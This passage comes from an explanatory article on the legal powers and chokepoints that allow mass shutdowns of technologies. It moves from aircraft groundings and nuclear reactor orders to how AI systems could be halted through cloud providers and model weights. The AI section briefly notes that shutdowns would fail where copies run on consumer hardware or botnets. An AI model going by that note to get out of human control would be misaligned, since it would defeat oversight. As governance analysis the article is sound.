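# Central points of control and legal powers that make mass technology shutdowns possible, and what exists for AI

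## What it takes to halt a whole class of machines

Governments occasionally order every machine of one kind to stop at once. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two crashes in five months. Within days nearly the whole world fleet had stopped flying, and officials did not have to seize or disable any aircraft.

Four conditions largely explain why the order worked, and they apply outside aviation too: someone knows where the machines are, few organizations have to obey, a legal power to order the halt already exists, and the operators comply. Any one of these can fail on its own. For example, a government may know the address of every machine but have no law that lets it stop them, or it may have the law but need ten thousand owners to obey.

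Regulators find machines mostly through records. Aircraft carry registration marks and a power reactor is hard to hide, but nobody keeps a list of laptops. A shutdown order can't physically stop a machine, so it depends on operators to obey. They do so because they fear the penalty or will need the regulator's cooperation later, and often also because they share the concern behind the order.

The legal condition is *standing authority*, a power to order a halt that already exists when the emergency begins. A legislature can create a new power during a crisis, but usually not in time. Having an off switch does not mean that anyone has the authority to order its use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) tabulates AI rules and frameworks by who may halt a system and what the halt applies to, and some of its entries for halting authority include the words "no external authority". One such framework asks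 organisations to have a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but gives nobody outside the organisation the power to make them use it.

### Why permits matter

The strongest kind of standing authority rests on *prior permission*, a rule that makes an activity unlawful until an authority allows it. An airline may fly an aircraft design only if a regulator has approved it with a type certificate, and a company may run a nuclear reactor only under an operating licence. When the regulator suspends or withdraws permission, continuing the activity becomes an offence. The operator then has to switch off its own machine, so the regulator doesn't need engineers on site or access to the controls.

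Permits also help meet the other conditions. The list of permit holders shows who runs which machines, and a holder that wants its permit back has a reason to obey. If experts disagree, a machine that needs prior permission stays off until its operator satisfies the regulator. Where no permit is required, the activity is lawful by default, and the government must find a prohibition that applies and defend it, perhaps in court, while the machine keeps running.

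Withdrawing a permit does not stop someone who never applied for one, so this method works best where running the machine in secret is impractical.

### Orders needed and residual activity

Two measures make very different technologies comparable. *Orders needed* is the number of separate bodies that must obey before nearly all of an activity stops. *Residual activity* is what keeps running after they have obeyed.

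Suppose three firms each run 30% of an activity, and small operators whom nobody has listed run the remaining 10%. The government needs to issue only three orders, and if all three firms obey, 10% of the activity continues. If 3,000 firms ran 0.03% each instead, full obedience would still leave 10%, but the government would have to issue 3,000 orders. Suppose also that one official needs one working day to find a firm, deliver the order and check that the machines have stopped. Ten officials could deal with the three firms in one day, but would need 300 working days for the 3,000 firms. After the first 20 of those days, 94% of the activity would still be running.

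Refusals change the picture in a less obvious way. In general, if operator *i* runs a share *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of the activity, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when that operator obeys and 0 when it does not (or never receives an order), then

residual activity = 1 − Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose each firm that receives an order has an independent 5% chance of refusing. Among 3,000 firms, about 150 refuse, and residual activity settles close to 14.5%. Among three firms, the average is also 14.5%, but there is an 86% chance that all three obey, which leaves 10% of the activity, and if a single firm refuses, 40% continues. A halt aimed at a few large operators is therefore fast but depends heavily on each of them. Its advantage is that a government facing one refusal knows which firm to pursue, whereas it would have to find 150 scattered firms before it could take legal action against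 them.

The number of orders needed also depends on who receives them. If those 3,000 firms all rent their machines from two suppliers and can get them nowhere else, the number falls from 3,000 to two. The suppliers are then a *chokepoint*, a body or facility that an activity must pass through, so that stopping it there stops the activity. An activity spread across many operators may still have a chokepoint further up the supply chain.

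### Hubs and gatekeepers

The best-known account of how states use chokepoints is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the international relations scholars Farrell and Newman. They describe economic networks as nodes, such as banks or internet exchange points, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because that is where the other customers are. These ordinary commercial choices produce hubs that nearly everyone depends on, even though nobody planned a point of control. A state with authority over a hub can watch what flows through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

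They argue that location alone is not enough, because the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and regulators able to use it.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself if it went on serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited such services to listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. In the terms above, the number of orders needed was one. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have managed this alone. The EU had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, but its decision-making was fragmented and its institutions were not flexible enough to act without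 American pressure. The United States would have struggled against firm European opposition, because SWIFT sat mainly in Europe. In 2018, however, the United States threatened SWIFT again, this time against European wishes, and SWIFT delisted key Iranian institutions, which complicates that reading a little.

The internet is the article's contrasting case. About 97% of intercontinental traffic ran over roughly 300 cables, and a handful of American companies handled a huge fraction of the world's data. The United States used this position for surveillance, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded, partly because it had committed to keeping online commerce mostly free of government control. It had jurisdiction over the hubs without the power to cut others off, which makes this the more instructive half of the article for anyone assessing AI by counting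 companies.

Farrell and Newman fairly call their two cases a plausibility probe, since two cases cannot establish a general law. Their theory also concerns coercion between states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the phenomenon by the bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network, and a regulator grounding an unsafe machine is not bargaining with anyone. The two requirements still apply to regulators, because a regulator without jurisdiction or a usable law cannot halt the machines, whatever its motive.

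An older school, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, holds that networks contain several possible hubs and that lopsided networks become more balanced over time. There is some evidence for this. In 2018, when the United States renewed its pressure over Iran, European politicians began discussing their own payment channels. But building a rival hub takes years, so this view weakens the case for a permanent ban at a chokepoint much more than the case for an emergency halt of a few weeks.

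Legal scholars reached a similar idea by studying liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it. He called this gatekeeper liability when private parties can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign a company's accounts. The state only has to make the gatekeeper willing to refuse, because the refusal itself disrupts the misconduct.

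Accountants are weak gatekeepers, though, because clients can take their business elsewhere. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes how American agencies create stronger gatekeepers by requiring very large firms to police their business partners, as the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to police app developers. Because such a firm controls access to a market, its threat to stop doing business with a partner can be devastating. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI developer looks more like one of these firms than like an accountant.

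*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability, which supplements the direct liability of individuals and firms, is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. That argument concerns deterrence. When the aim is to stop something by tomorrow, the simpler comparison is how many orders each route requires. A government can order three operators directly and has little use for a gatekeeper. If 3,000 operators share two suppliers, going through the suppliers may be the only practical route, although cutting off all of a supplier's customers would also hit those who were doing nothing dangerous.

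### What an AI model is and who supplies it

An AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. During *training*, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little until the output improves. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a question. Both use *compute*, or processing capacity. Because training and inference are separate, an order that stops all training leaves every existing model running.

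The supply chain begins with chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design specialised processors called AI accelerators. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, using machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. The accelerators go into data centres, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computing capacity. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use it to train models, which deployers build into products for users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists interfaces, applications and APIs (which let one program send requests to another) as ways users reach a model.

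Some companies work in more than one layer. OpenAI develops models and runs its own chatbot, while Google rents out computers and also trains models on them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the supply chain as a network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They began with 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and used an AI model to extract the relationships described in them. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. Most of these depend on others further up the chain, so the number of orders needed for a shutdown depends on how few firms control a layer that the rest cannot do without, not on the total number of organisations. The map misses private deals that do not appear in public documents, and its coverage is densest around the large developers.

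The cloud is the layer that has attracted the most interest as a gatekeeper. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that advanced models run in data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, and that cloud providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. With these records, a provider could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure the compute consumed, which would provide much of the visibility needed. It could not see what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. For enforcement, the paper suggests that providers could refuse service to unlicensed developers or disable a system that has become uncontrollable. Refusing service to unlicensed developers would require a form of prior permission, because a licensing system would have to be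 in place first.

Two features of the industry complicate this plan. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so the gatekeeper would have to refuse service to itself. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to cover this in-house computing. On a smaller scale, *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a user may host AI hardware on its own premises, with no cloud provider involved.

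Whether that second gap matters depends mostly on who has the weights. The weights of a *closed-weight model*, such as the main models behind ChatGPT, stay on servers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users reach the model over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

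*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" if they are contained in data centres. Its more pessimistic scenario has many copies running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If nobody has stolen a closed-weight model's weights, only the developer or the few companies that host it must obey a shutdown order. With an open-weight model, everyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it is a separate operator, and there is no register of who has copies.

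## Grounding an aircraft type, from the DC-10 to the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners are far easier to trace than copies of an AI model, and each one flies for a company that needs the regulator's approval to stay in business. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has several times relied on this to ground a whole type of airliner. It used a different legal tool in each of three of these groundings: the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 in 2025.

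### The chain of permits

An American airliner needs several permits before it may carry passengers or freight. Judge Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, a case about the DC-10, quoted the statute behind the permits for aircraft. With the permits for airlines and crews added, the chain looks like this:

1. **Type certificate.** The manufacturer submits a design. The FAA investigates it, requires tests (including flight tests), and approves the design if it meets the minimum safety standards.
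2. **Production certificate.** The FAA lets the manufacturer build copies once it is satisfied that they will match the approved design.
3. **Airworthiness certificate.** The owner of each aircraft applies separately. The FAA checks that this particular aircraft conforms to the type certificate and, after an inspection, that it is in a condition to fly safely.
4. **Operating certificate.** The airline needs its own permission to work as an air carrier.
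5. **Airman certificates.** Pilots and mechanics each hold a personal licence.

An airworthiness certificate depends on conformity with the type certificate, so the FAA can ground every American aircraft of one design by acting on a single document. The operating certificate and the crew's licences don't depend on any particular design, but they help enforce a grounding because an airline or pilot that ignores the order can lose them.

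The FAA may suspend or revoke any of these permits. Ordinarily it must first tell the holder why and hear the answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates accidents, and the appeal puts the FAA's order on hold. In an emergency, according to provisions quoted in *Case Notes* (Allen, Leachman and colleagues, 1976), the FAA may act at once without notice or a hearing, its order stays in force during the appeal, and the NTSB has sixty days to decide. This is an *immediately effective order*, which people must obey at once, with any hearing or appeal held later.

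Air East, a small Pennsylvania airline, challenged this power in court. One of its aircraft had crashed in January 1974, killing twelve people, and after a seven-week investigation the FAA revoked the company's certificate without a prior hearing. An administrative law judge then heard 25 days of testimony and argument and upheld the revocation, as did the NTSB. Air East argued that the lack of an earlier hearing had denied it due process, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 1975. Judges can still require the FAA to show evidence of an emergency. In a 1973 case that Allen and colleagues also describe, a court blocked an emergency revocation because the FAA had offered none.

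The FAA has three main tools for grounding a whole aircraft type, and they differ in how the aircraft return to the air. If the FAA suspends the type certificate, the aircraft stay down until the agency is satisfied that the design meets the certification standards. An *emergency airworthiness directive* is a binding safety rule for one design. Owners may fly again after carrying out the required inspections and repairs, so a fleet can return one aircraft at a time. An emergency order can ban flights by the type while leaving every certificate in place, and it lasts until the FAA withdraws it.

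### The order of 13 March 2019

The FAA used an emergency order to ground the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), fits on two pages of the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal.

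Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, relied on two existing sections of federal law. Under 49 U.S.C. 40113(a), the head of the FAA may take necessary and appropriate action to carry out his safety duties, including issuing orders. Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), he may issue orders that take effect immediately once he determines that an emergency related to safety in air commerce requires immediate action. Neither section is specific to one aircraft or kind of fault. Allen and colleagues quote a very similar version of the emergency power from the 1970 edition of the US Code.

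Elwell found only that the Ethiopian crash had "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash, enough to justify investigating whether the two had a shared cause. He relied on new evidence from the wreckage about the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration just after take-off and newly refined satellite data about its flight path. He did not have to prove that the crashes had a shared cause or that the design was unsafe. If the law had required that proof first, the MAX would probably have kept flying for months, since the review that followed took twenty months.

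The order barred American certificated operators from flying the MAX anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in US territory. Southwest Airlines could not fly one between two airports in Mexico, and Air Canada could not land one in Chicago. The order did not apply to Air China flying a MAX between two Chinese cities.

Any halt order also has to deal with machines that are already running. A MAX in the air when the FAA issued the order could continue to its next planned landing but could not take off again. After that, the only legal flights were a small number that the FAA had individually approved, either under special permits for flights without passengers, such as taking an aircraft to a storage or repair base, or under experimental certificates for testing design changes.

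The fines for violating the order look small compared with the cost of an airliner, at up to $13,333 per flight for a small business or an individual other than a crew member, and up to $1,466 for a pilot. A pilot could also lose their licence, and an airline could lose its operating certificate, which would have grounded its other aircraft too. The FAA could go to court to enforce the order. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

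The order had few recipients, because American, Southwest and United were the only US airlines that flew the MAX. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) lists 74 aircraft on the US register as of 11 March, out of 387 worldwide, and names 59 operators across all countries. A few of these operators, such as Fertitta Enterprises, were not airlines, so the order may have had one or two more US recipients. Boeing put the worldwide fleet at 371.

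The grounding order had no end date. The FAA lifted it for the existing American fleet in November 2020, but only when it published Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required corrective action on each aircraft before it could fly again. An ordinary safety rule thus replaced the emergency order without a gap in which an unmodified American MAX could lawfully take off. The airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance work, and the FAA reserved for itself the certification of every new MAX built during the grounding.

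### Who grounded the rest of the world's fleet

The FAA was among the last to act. On 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash, it sent other regulators a notice about the aircraft and, according to the aviation news service AIN, said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March, according to the FAA's log of statements (FAA, 2021), Elwell said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other civil aviation authority had supplied data that would warrant action.

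Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* reports that airlines and regulators from dozens of countries, including those of the European Union, had grounded their fleets before the FAA acted. Canada banned the MAX from its airspace on 13 March, citing new satellite data. A few hours later, at about 2:30 p.m. in Washington, President Trump announced the American grounding. According to AIN, the three American airlines were by then the last operators still flying the type, and the FAA was the last authority in the world still allowing it.

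No single authority grounded the world's 737 MAX fleet. The FAA's ban on American operators covered 74 of the 387 aircraft, or 19%. If no other country had acted, the remaining 81% could have kept flying outside US territory. A few dozen separate national decisions, made within about three days, stopped the whole fleet. These decisions needed no common command because each country already had a regulator with power over its own airlines, and all of the regulators had seen the same two crashes.

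The FAA had the same legal powers on 10 March as on 13 March, so they do little to explain its delay. Elwell told reporters that the FAA had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data". There is a case for waiting, because a grounding is expensive and a regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion may have to do it often. But two nearly new aircraft of the same design had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and the FAA eventually acted on a finding only that a common cause was possible. Members of Congress had also been calling for a grounding, and Trump had expressed misgivings. It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced the decision alongside the new evidence.

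On 13 March, Boeing recommended that the FAA suspend operations of the entire global MAX fleet, while insisting that it had full confidence in the aircraft. A manufacturer has no legal power to stop an airline, but its advice can reach operators in every country. Boeing's advice came too late to explain why the foreign fleets stopped. A clearer example of such advice came in April 2021, when Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily withdraw certain MAX aircraft because a manufacturing problem could affect a backup power control unit. The FAA's statement that day mentioned only Boeing's recommendation and the agency's contacts with the airlines and the manufacturer, not a grounding order.

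Lifting the grounding was as decentralised as imposing it. Elwell explained that the United States, as the MAX's "State of Design", had to give countries that operated the aircraft the information they needed to fly it safely. This duty did not entitle the FAA to decide for them. In September 2019 the FAA briefed more than 50 foreign officials who each had a role in clearing the aircraft in their own countries. Its 2020 order lifting the ban applied only to American carriers and American-registered aircraft, so other countries could keep their MAX fleets grounded.

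### The DC-10 in June 1979

Forty years earlier, the FAA had acted against the permit at the top of the chain. On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing. As they tore away, they cut hydraulic and electrical lines, and some of that wing's slats, movable panels that help it lift at low speed, retracted. The crew slowed down, normally the right response to a lost engine, without knowing that the damaged wing now needed more speed. The wing stalled, and all 271 people on board died.

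The FAA first tried narrower measures. On 28 May it told American operators to inspect the points where the pylon attached to the wing. These inspections revealed cracks and other defects, so on 29 May the FAA grounded all domestic DC-10s until the airlines had done more thorough checks. The NTSB then found that some maintenance crews had been removing the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift, against the manufacturer's instructions, and that this could crack the mounting. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, next grounded only the aircraft that had gone through the forklift procedure, a step that Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* describes as tentative.

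On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed cracks in two more American Airlines DC-10s, which the first inspections had missed. It first concluded that faulty maintenance had not caused the cracks, but reversed that conclusion after reviewing the maintenance reports. At 2:20 the next morning Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate and made the airworthiness certificate of every US-registered DC-10 ineffective. The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*, published in New Zealand that July, listed 138 aircraft and eight domestic users, so eight companies had to comply with the order.

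This order did not cover foreign-registered DC-10s, which flew on certificates from their own countries. The Press counted another 137 of these. At six o'clock that evening Bond therefore issued a second measure, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979), which banned DC-10 landings and takeoffs anywhere in the United States. Foreign DC-10s already in the country, or on their way to it, could leave by the most direct route without passengers or cargo.

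In July a judge named William Fowler ruled in favour of the airlines and said he would lift the grounding order within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. According to *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979), an FAA lawyer replied that the agency would appeal to the full safety board, and that the DC-10s would in any case remain grounded under the separate ban on landings and take-offs. That ban covered American aircraft as well as foreign ones, so the airlines would have had to defeat both measures. Meanwhile a federal judge in Washington, Aubrey Robinson, required a 24-hour delay before flights resumed, so that he could review the findings behind any decision to lift the grounding.

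### Treaty limits and *British Caledonian v. Bond*

A number of foreign governments, including the home governments of the airlines that later sued, at first followed the American decision and provisionally suspended the airworthiness certificates of their own DC-10s. European regulators and airlines then agreed on a special inspection and maintenance programme, which a review board representing 14 nations and 13 airlines approved in Zurich on 18 June. Britain restored its certificates the next day, and other European states took similar action.

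The United States kept its ban. By late June European DC-10s were flying again everywhere except to America, cleared by regulators who had examined the problem and disagreed with the FAA about the remedy. On 25 June a European delegation asked the Americans to exempt the recertified aircraft, but the Americans refused. Airlines outside Europe also lost money. By early July the grounding had cost Air New Zealand $7.5 million, according to The Press. The airline was flying smaller DC-8s to the United States and at one point hired a Boeing 747 from Pan American.

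British Caledonian Airways sued on 27 June, and Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair filed their own petition in July. The airlines relied on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, and on agreements between the United States and their home countries. Article 33 of the Convention requires each member country to recognise the airworthiness certificates that other members give to aircraft on their registers, unless the certificates were issued under requirements below the international minimum standards. The Federal Aviation Act required the FAA to act consistently with American treaty obligations.

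The FAA ended both the suspension and the ban on 13 July 1979, and the government argued that the court no longer had anything to decide. Robb, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed because the FAA still claimed the power to issue another emergency order, and an order lasting five weeks would nearly always expire before a court could rule on it. He also held that Article 33 took effect without further legislation from Congress, so the airlines could rely on it in court.

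The FAA's case was weak on the substance because it had never accused any of the foreign governments of falling below the minimum standards. It offered several other grounds for the ban, but the court accepted none of them.

The government pointed to Article 9(b) of the Convention, which lets a country temporarily restrict or prohibit flying over its territory in an emergency. Robb read this as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to ban one type because its design was in doubt. The government also cited bilateral agreements that let it immediately revoke or suspend a foreign airline's permission in certain cases, including a foreign government's failure to maintain safety standards. Again, the FAA had alleged no such failure. Robb acknowledged that such an accusation was diplomatically sensitive, but held that a government wishing to rely on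 it "must grasp that nettle".

Finally, the government argued that if the foreign certificates depended on the American type certificate, suspending it removed their basis, and the United States no longer had to recognise them. Robb expressed no opinion on whether this was right in principle. The record did not show that the foreign certificates depended on the American one, and the British authority had asked for additional evidence, including on metal fatigue. Robb therefore left open whether a country that designs an aircraft can undo foreign certificates by withdrawing its own approval.

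The court set aside the ban on foreign DC-10s in 1981, but by then the ban had been in force for all five weeks that the FAA wanted. The airlines hoped to claim damages in another court, and Robb took no position on whether they could. The ruling is a weak limit on emergency action, because a government that expects to lose in court two years later might still issue the order. It does restrict long bans on aircraft that another country has examined and cleared.

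Robb's reasoning also raises doubts about the 737 MAX order. In 2019 the FAA again banned foreign-registered aircraft of one type from US territory, again without finding that any foreign regulator had fallen below the minimum standards, and the order cites only domestic law. A country that still considered its MAX fleet airworthy might therefore have had a good case against the order. But according to AIN, every other authority had already suspended the aircraft, so the FAA had no foreign certificate to override. The FAA paid more attention to the treaty when it rescinded the order in 2020. It said it would apply Article 33 and the Convention's airworthiness standards to foreign MAXs, and restrict access where the home authority required neither the amended design nor an alternative at least as safe.

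### The MD-11 grounding of November 2025

The MD-11, a later relative of the DC-10, was grounded after a very similar failure. On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo flight lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and hit industrial buildings near the airport, killing at least 14 people. The NTSB's preliminary report described fatigue cracks in a part that attached the engine to the wing.

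This time, two of the three operators of the MD-11's cargo version grounded their aircraft before the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 8 November. According to Air Cargo News, Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, recommended on 7 November that all three suspend flights, and UPS grounded its fleet immediately. FedEx also grounded its MD-11s before the FAA acted, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The third operator was Western Global, which AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11* lists among the carriers affected.

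The directive still mattered, because a company that has grounded its own fleet can reverse that decision. From 8 November, no American MD-11 could fly until its owner had inspected it and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. On 14 November the agency extended this to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a related model, because their pylons were similar in design. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the number of American-registered aircraft covered at 167. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* estimated from Flightradar24 flight-tracking data that the extension would affect only eight aircraft in practice.

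An airworthiness directive is formally a regulation, and American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it. The FAA skipped this step under an exception for "good cause", arguing that the danger was too serious to wait. It also had no firm data for estimating the cost of the inspections and repairs. It sent the directive straight to all known American owners and operators, and the directive bound them as soon as they received it. The FAA later published it in the *Federal Register*, which extended it to anyone the agency had missed. With an accurate list of owners, the agency could put a nationwide rule into force by contacting them directly.

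The owners had to wait six months for an approved method of inspecting the aircraft. On 24 April 2026 a member of Congress, McGarvey (2026), urged the FAA to ground the type permanently through another emergency directive. The FAA instead announced on 11 May that it had approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Two FedEx aircraft had resumed commercial flights the day before, after completing the required work, according to BSS's *MD-11, aircraft in fatal crash, cleared for US flight once more* (2026).

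UPS never returned its MD-11s to service. Its chief executive announced in January that the company would speed up their retirement, and by May it no longer operated any. FedEx has 29 MD-11s and had returned most of them to service by 30 September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). FedEx plans to retire the last of them by 2032. In late November 2026, one of them ran off the end of a runway in Miami without injuring its crew, and AVweb's *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami* reports that the NTSB is investigating.

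## Idling nuclear reactors through their operating licences

A power reactor is even easier to find than an airliner, and it has a single operator. But the reactors in this section had no equivalent of an airliner's type certificate, so a regulator that discovered a shared fault had to work out which reactors had it and then act on each operating licence separately.

American regulators idled reactors this way in 1979, and French regulators did so in 2016. In March 2011 German authorities used a similar power against reactors in which nobody had found a new fault, and courts later ruled the action unlawful. That May, Japan's prime minister stopped a nuclear plant without issuing a legal order.

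### What a licence holder has to accept

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to run a commercial reactor without a licence from the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An order from the head of the NRC's reactor office to the Virginia Electric and Power Company describes one such licence, which let the company run a single reactor, Surry 1, at up to 2,441 megawatts of heat (Denton, 1979).

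A licence holder must also stay within technical limits, admit inspectors and report faults. The Act lets the NRC revoke a licence if the agency later discovers any condition that would have justified refusing it.

To stop a reactor, the regulator suspends permission to generate power and leaves the operator's other duties in force. It usually shouldn't revoke the whole licence, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends and someone has to keep cooling it. This heat starts at about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power and falls to well under 1% after a few days.

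### Obeying first and arguing later

Section 2.202 of the NRC's regulations, published on the government's eCFR site as *Orders*, governs these orders. The NRC may issue one because of an alleged violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts it considers sufficient. The licence holder must answer within twenty days, unless the order sets another deadline, and may demand a hearing.

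The NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that someone broke the rules wilfully. It must give its reasons. The licence holder must then obey, but can ask the presiding official before the full hearing to set aside the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacked adequate evidence.

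The licence holder must support that objection with evidence, and the NRC's staff have five days to respond. The staff must then persuade the presiding official that they have adequate evidence for both the order and its urgency. The official cannot pause the order in the meantime. Even if the licence holder wins, the reactor stays off until the commissioners who run the NRC decide what to do.

These rules strongly favour the regulator. Adequate evidence is a much lower standard than proof that a reactor is unsafe, and the NRC's commissioners decide what happens after a successful objection. The argument for the rules is that wrongly delaying a shutdown could contaminate a region, which is worse than the money lost in a mistaken shutdown. The rules also remove most of the benefit of suing just to gain time, because the reactor earns nothing during the case.

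The present wording dates from 1991 and later amendments. In 1979 the NRC used an earlier procedure, the "order to show cause", which followed much the same sequence.

### The five American reactors of March 1979

A fault in a computer program led to the 1979 orders. Stone & Webster, an engineering company that had designed several nuclear plants, used the program to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes. According to an NRC letter, a review of the stress calculation for an overweight valve revealed the problem.

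An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically. The program predicted the load from each movement separately, then added the two figures with their plus and minus signs. If it predicted a load of +100 from the horizontal shaking and −80 from the vertical shaking at one point on a pipe, its total would be 20.

That total is wrong because the two peaks needn't arrive together, so an engineer can't count on one to cancel the other. A cautious engineer would ignore the signs and get 180. The method that had become standard takes the square root of the sum of the squares:

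√(100² + 80²) ≈ 128.

In this example, the program calculates less than a sixth of the load that the standard method gives. The error was serious mainly in stretches of pipe where each direction of shaking produced both horizontal and vertical loads. Adding the signed figures would have been acceptable only with a far more complex analysis that tracked the shaking over time.

The operator of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania explained the error to NRC staff at a meeting on 8 March 1979 and shut down its reactor the next day. The staff then asked Stone & Webster whether Surry had the same problem, and the company replied that it had used the same revision of the program there. NRC engineers spent the weekend at its offices reviewing designs and calculations and, according to an NRC notice, found several cases of pipe stress above the allowed limits. The notice lists FitzPatrick in New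 York and Maine Yankee in Maine as other plants where Stone & Webster had used the program.

On 13 March the NRC issued a separate order for each of the five reactors: Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, Surry 1 and Surry 2. The orders bound four operators, because Virginia Electric owned both Surry units. It had 48 hours to put Surry 1 into cold shutdown, with the cooling water below boiling point. Surry 2 was already off for repairs and had to stay off. Beaver Valley had also stopped already, so the orders shut down at most three running reactors.

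Denton found that an earthquake could do widespread damage, possibly disabling the backup systems along with the main ones, and that this possibility justified stopping the reactors until the companies had redone the calculations. He did not claim that an earthquake was coming or that any particular pipe would break, and he did not accuse Virginia Electric of misconduct. The NRC said in written answers that the government had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads when it originally reviewed the plants, and that industry practice varied. If the law had required a deliberate breach, the NRC would have had great difficulty acting that week.

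The episode also shows how hard it can be to know which machines to stop. The reactors' locations were well known, but the NRC had no list of those that depended on the faulty program and had to get one from the firm that had used it. In the same letter, the NRC acknowledged that it was troubled by how long the discovery had taken, and in May it sent inspectors to examine whether someone should have reported the error sooner.

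The halt took two days, but correcting the calculations took much longer. According to an NRC planning document from that spring, more than 200 computer runs had to be repeated. Stone & Webster's engineers, then the plants' owners, and then the NRC had to review each one. If nobody requested a hearing and no pipe supports needed rebuilding, the staff expected Maine Yankee to restart at the end of April, Beaver Valley in mid or late May, and the other three in late May or early June. Even in this best case, the first plant to restart would go about seven weeks without selling power.

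The orders drew attention, and possibly complaints, from outside the industry. The NRC (1979) wrote to a businessman in Maine who had sent President Carter a telegram about them. The commissioners also discussed whether Maine Yankee could return to service, and a transcript of a later NRC meeting shows that they had left open whether the plant would need further work. By the time of that meeting, the staff had added eleven of the country's oldest plants to their list for earthquake review.

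### Suspect steel in France

A single electricity company, EDF, operated France's reactors, so the nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), needed to instruct only one company. ASN still moved more gradually than the NRC had.

In late 2014, tests revealed too much carbon in parts of the steel vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville. Excess carbon can let cracks spread more easily through steel. ASN asked EDF to look for the same problem in the reactors it was already running, and EDF found it in steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. The suspect parts were the channel heads, heavy steel bowls at the bottom of the generators. The safety case for a French reactor assumes that a channel head will not break, so the reactor has no backup designed to cope if one does.

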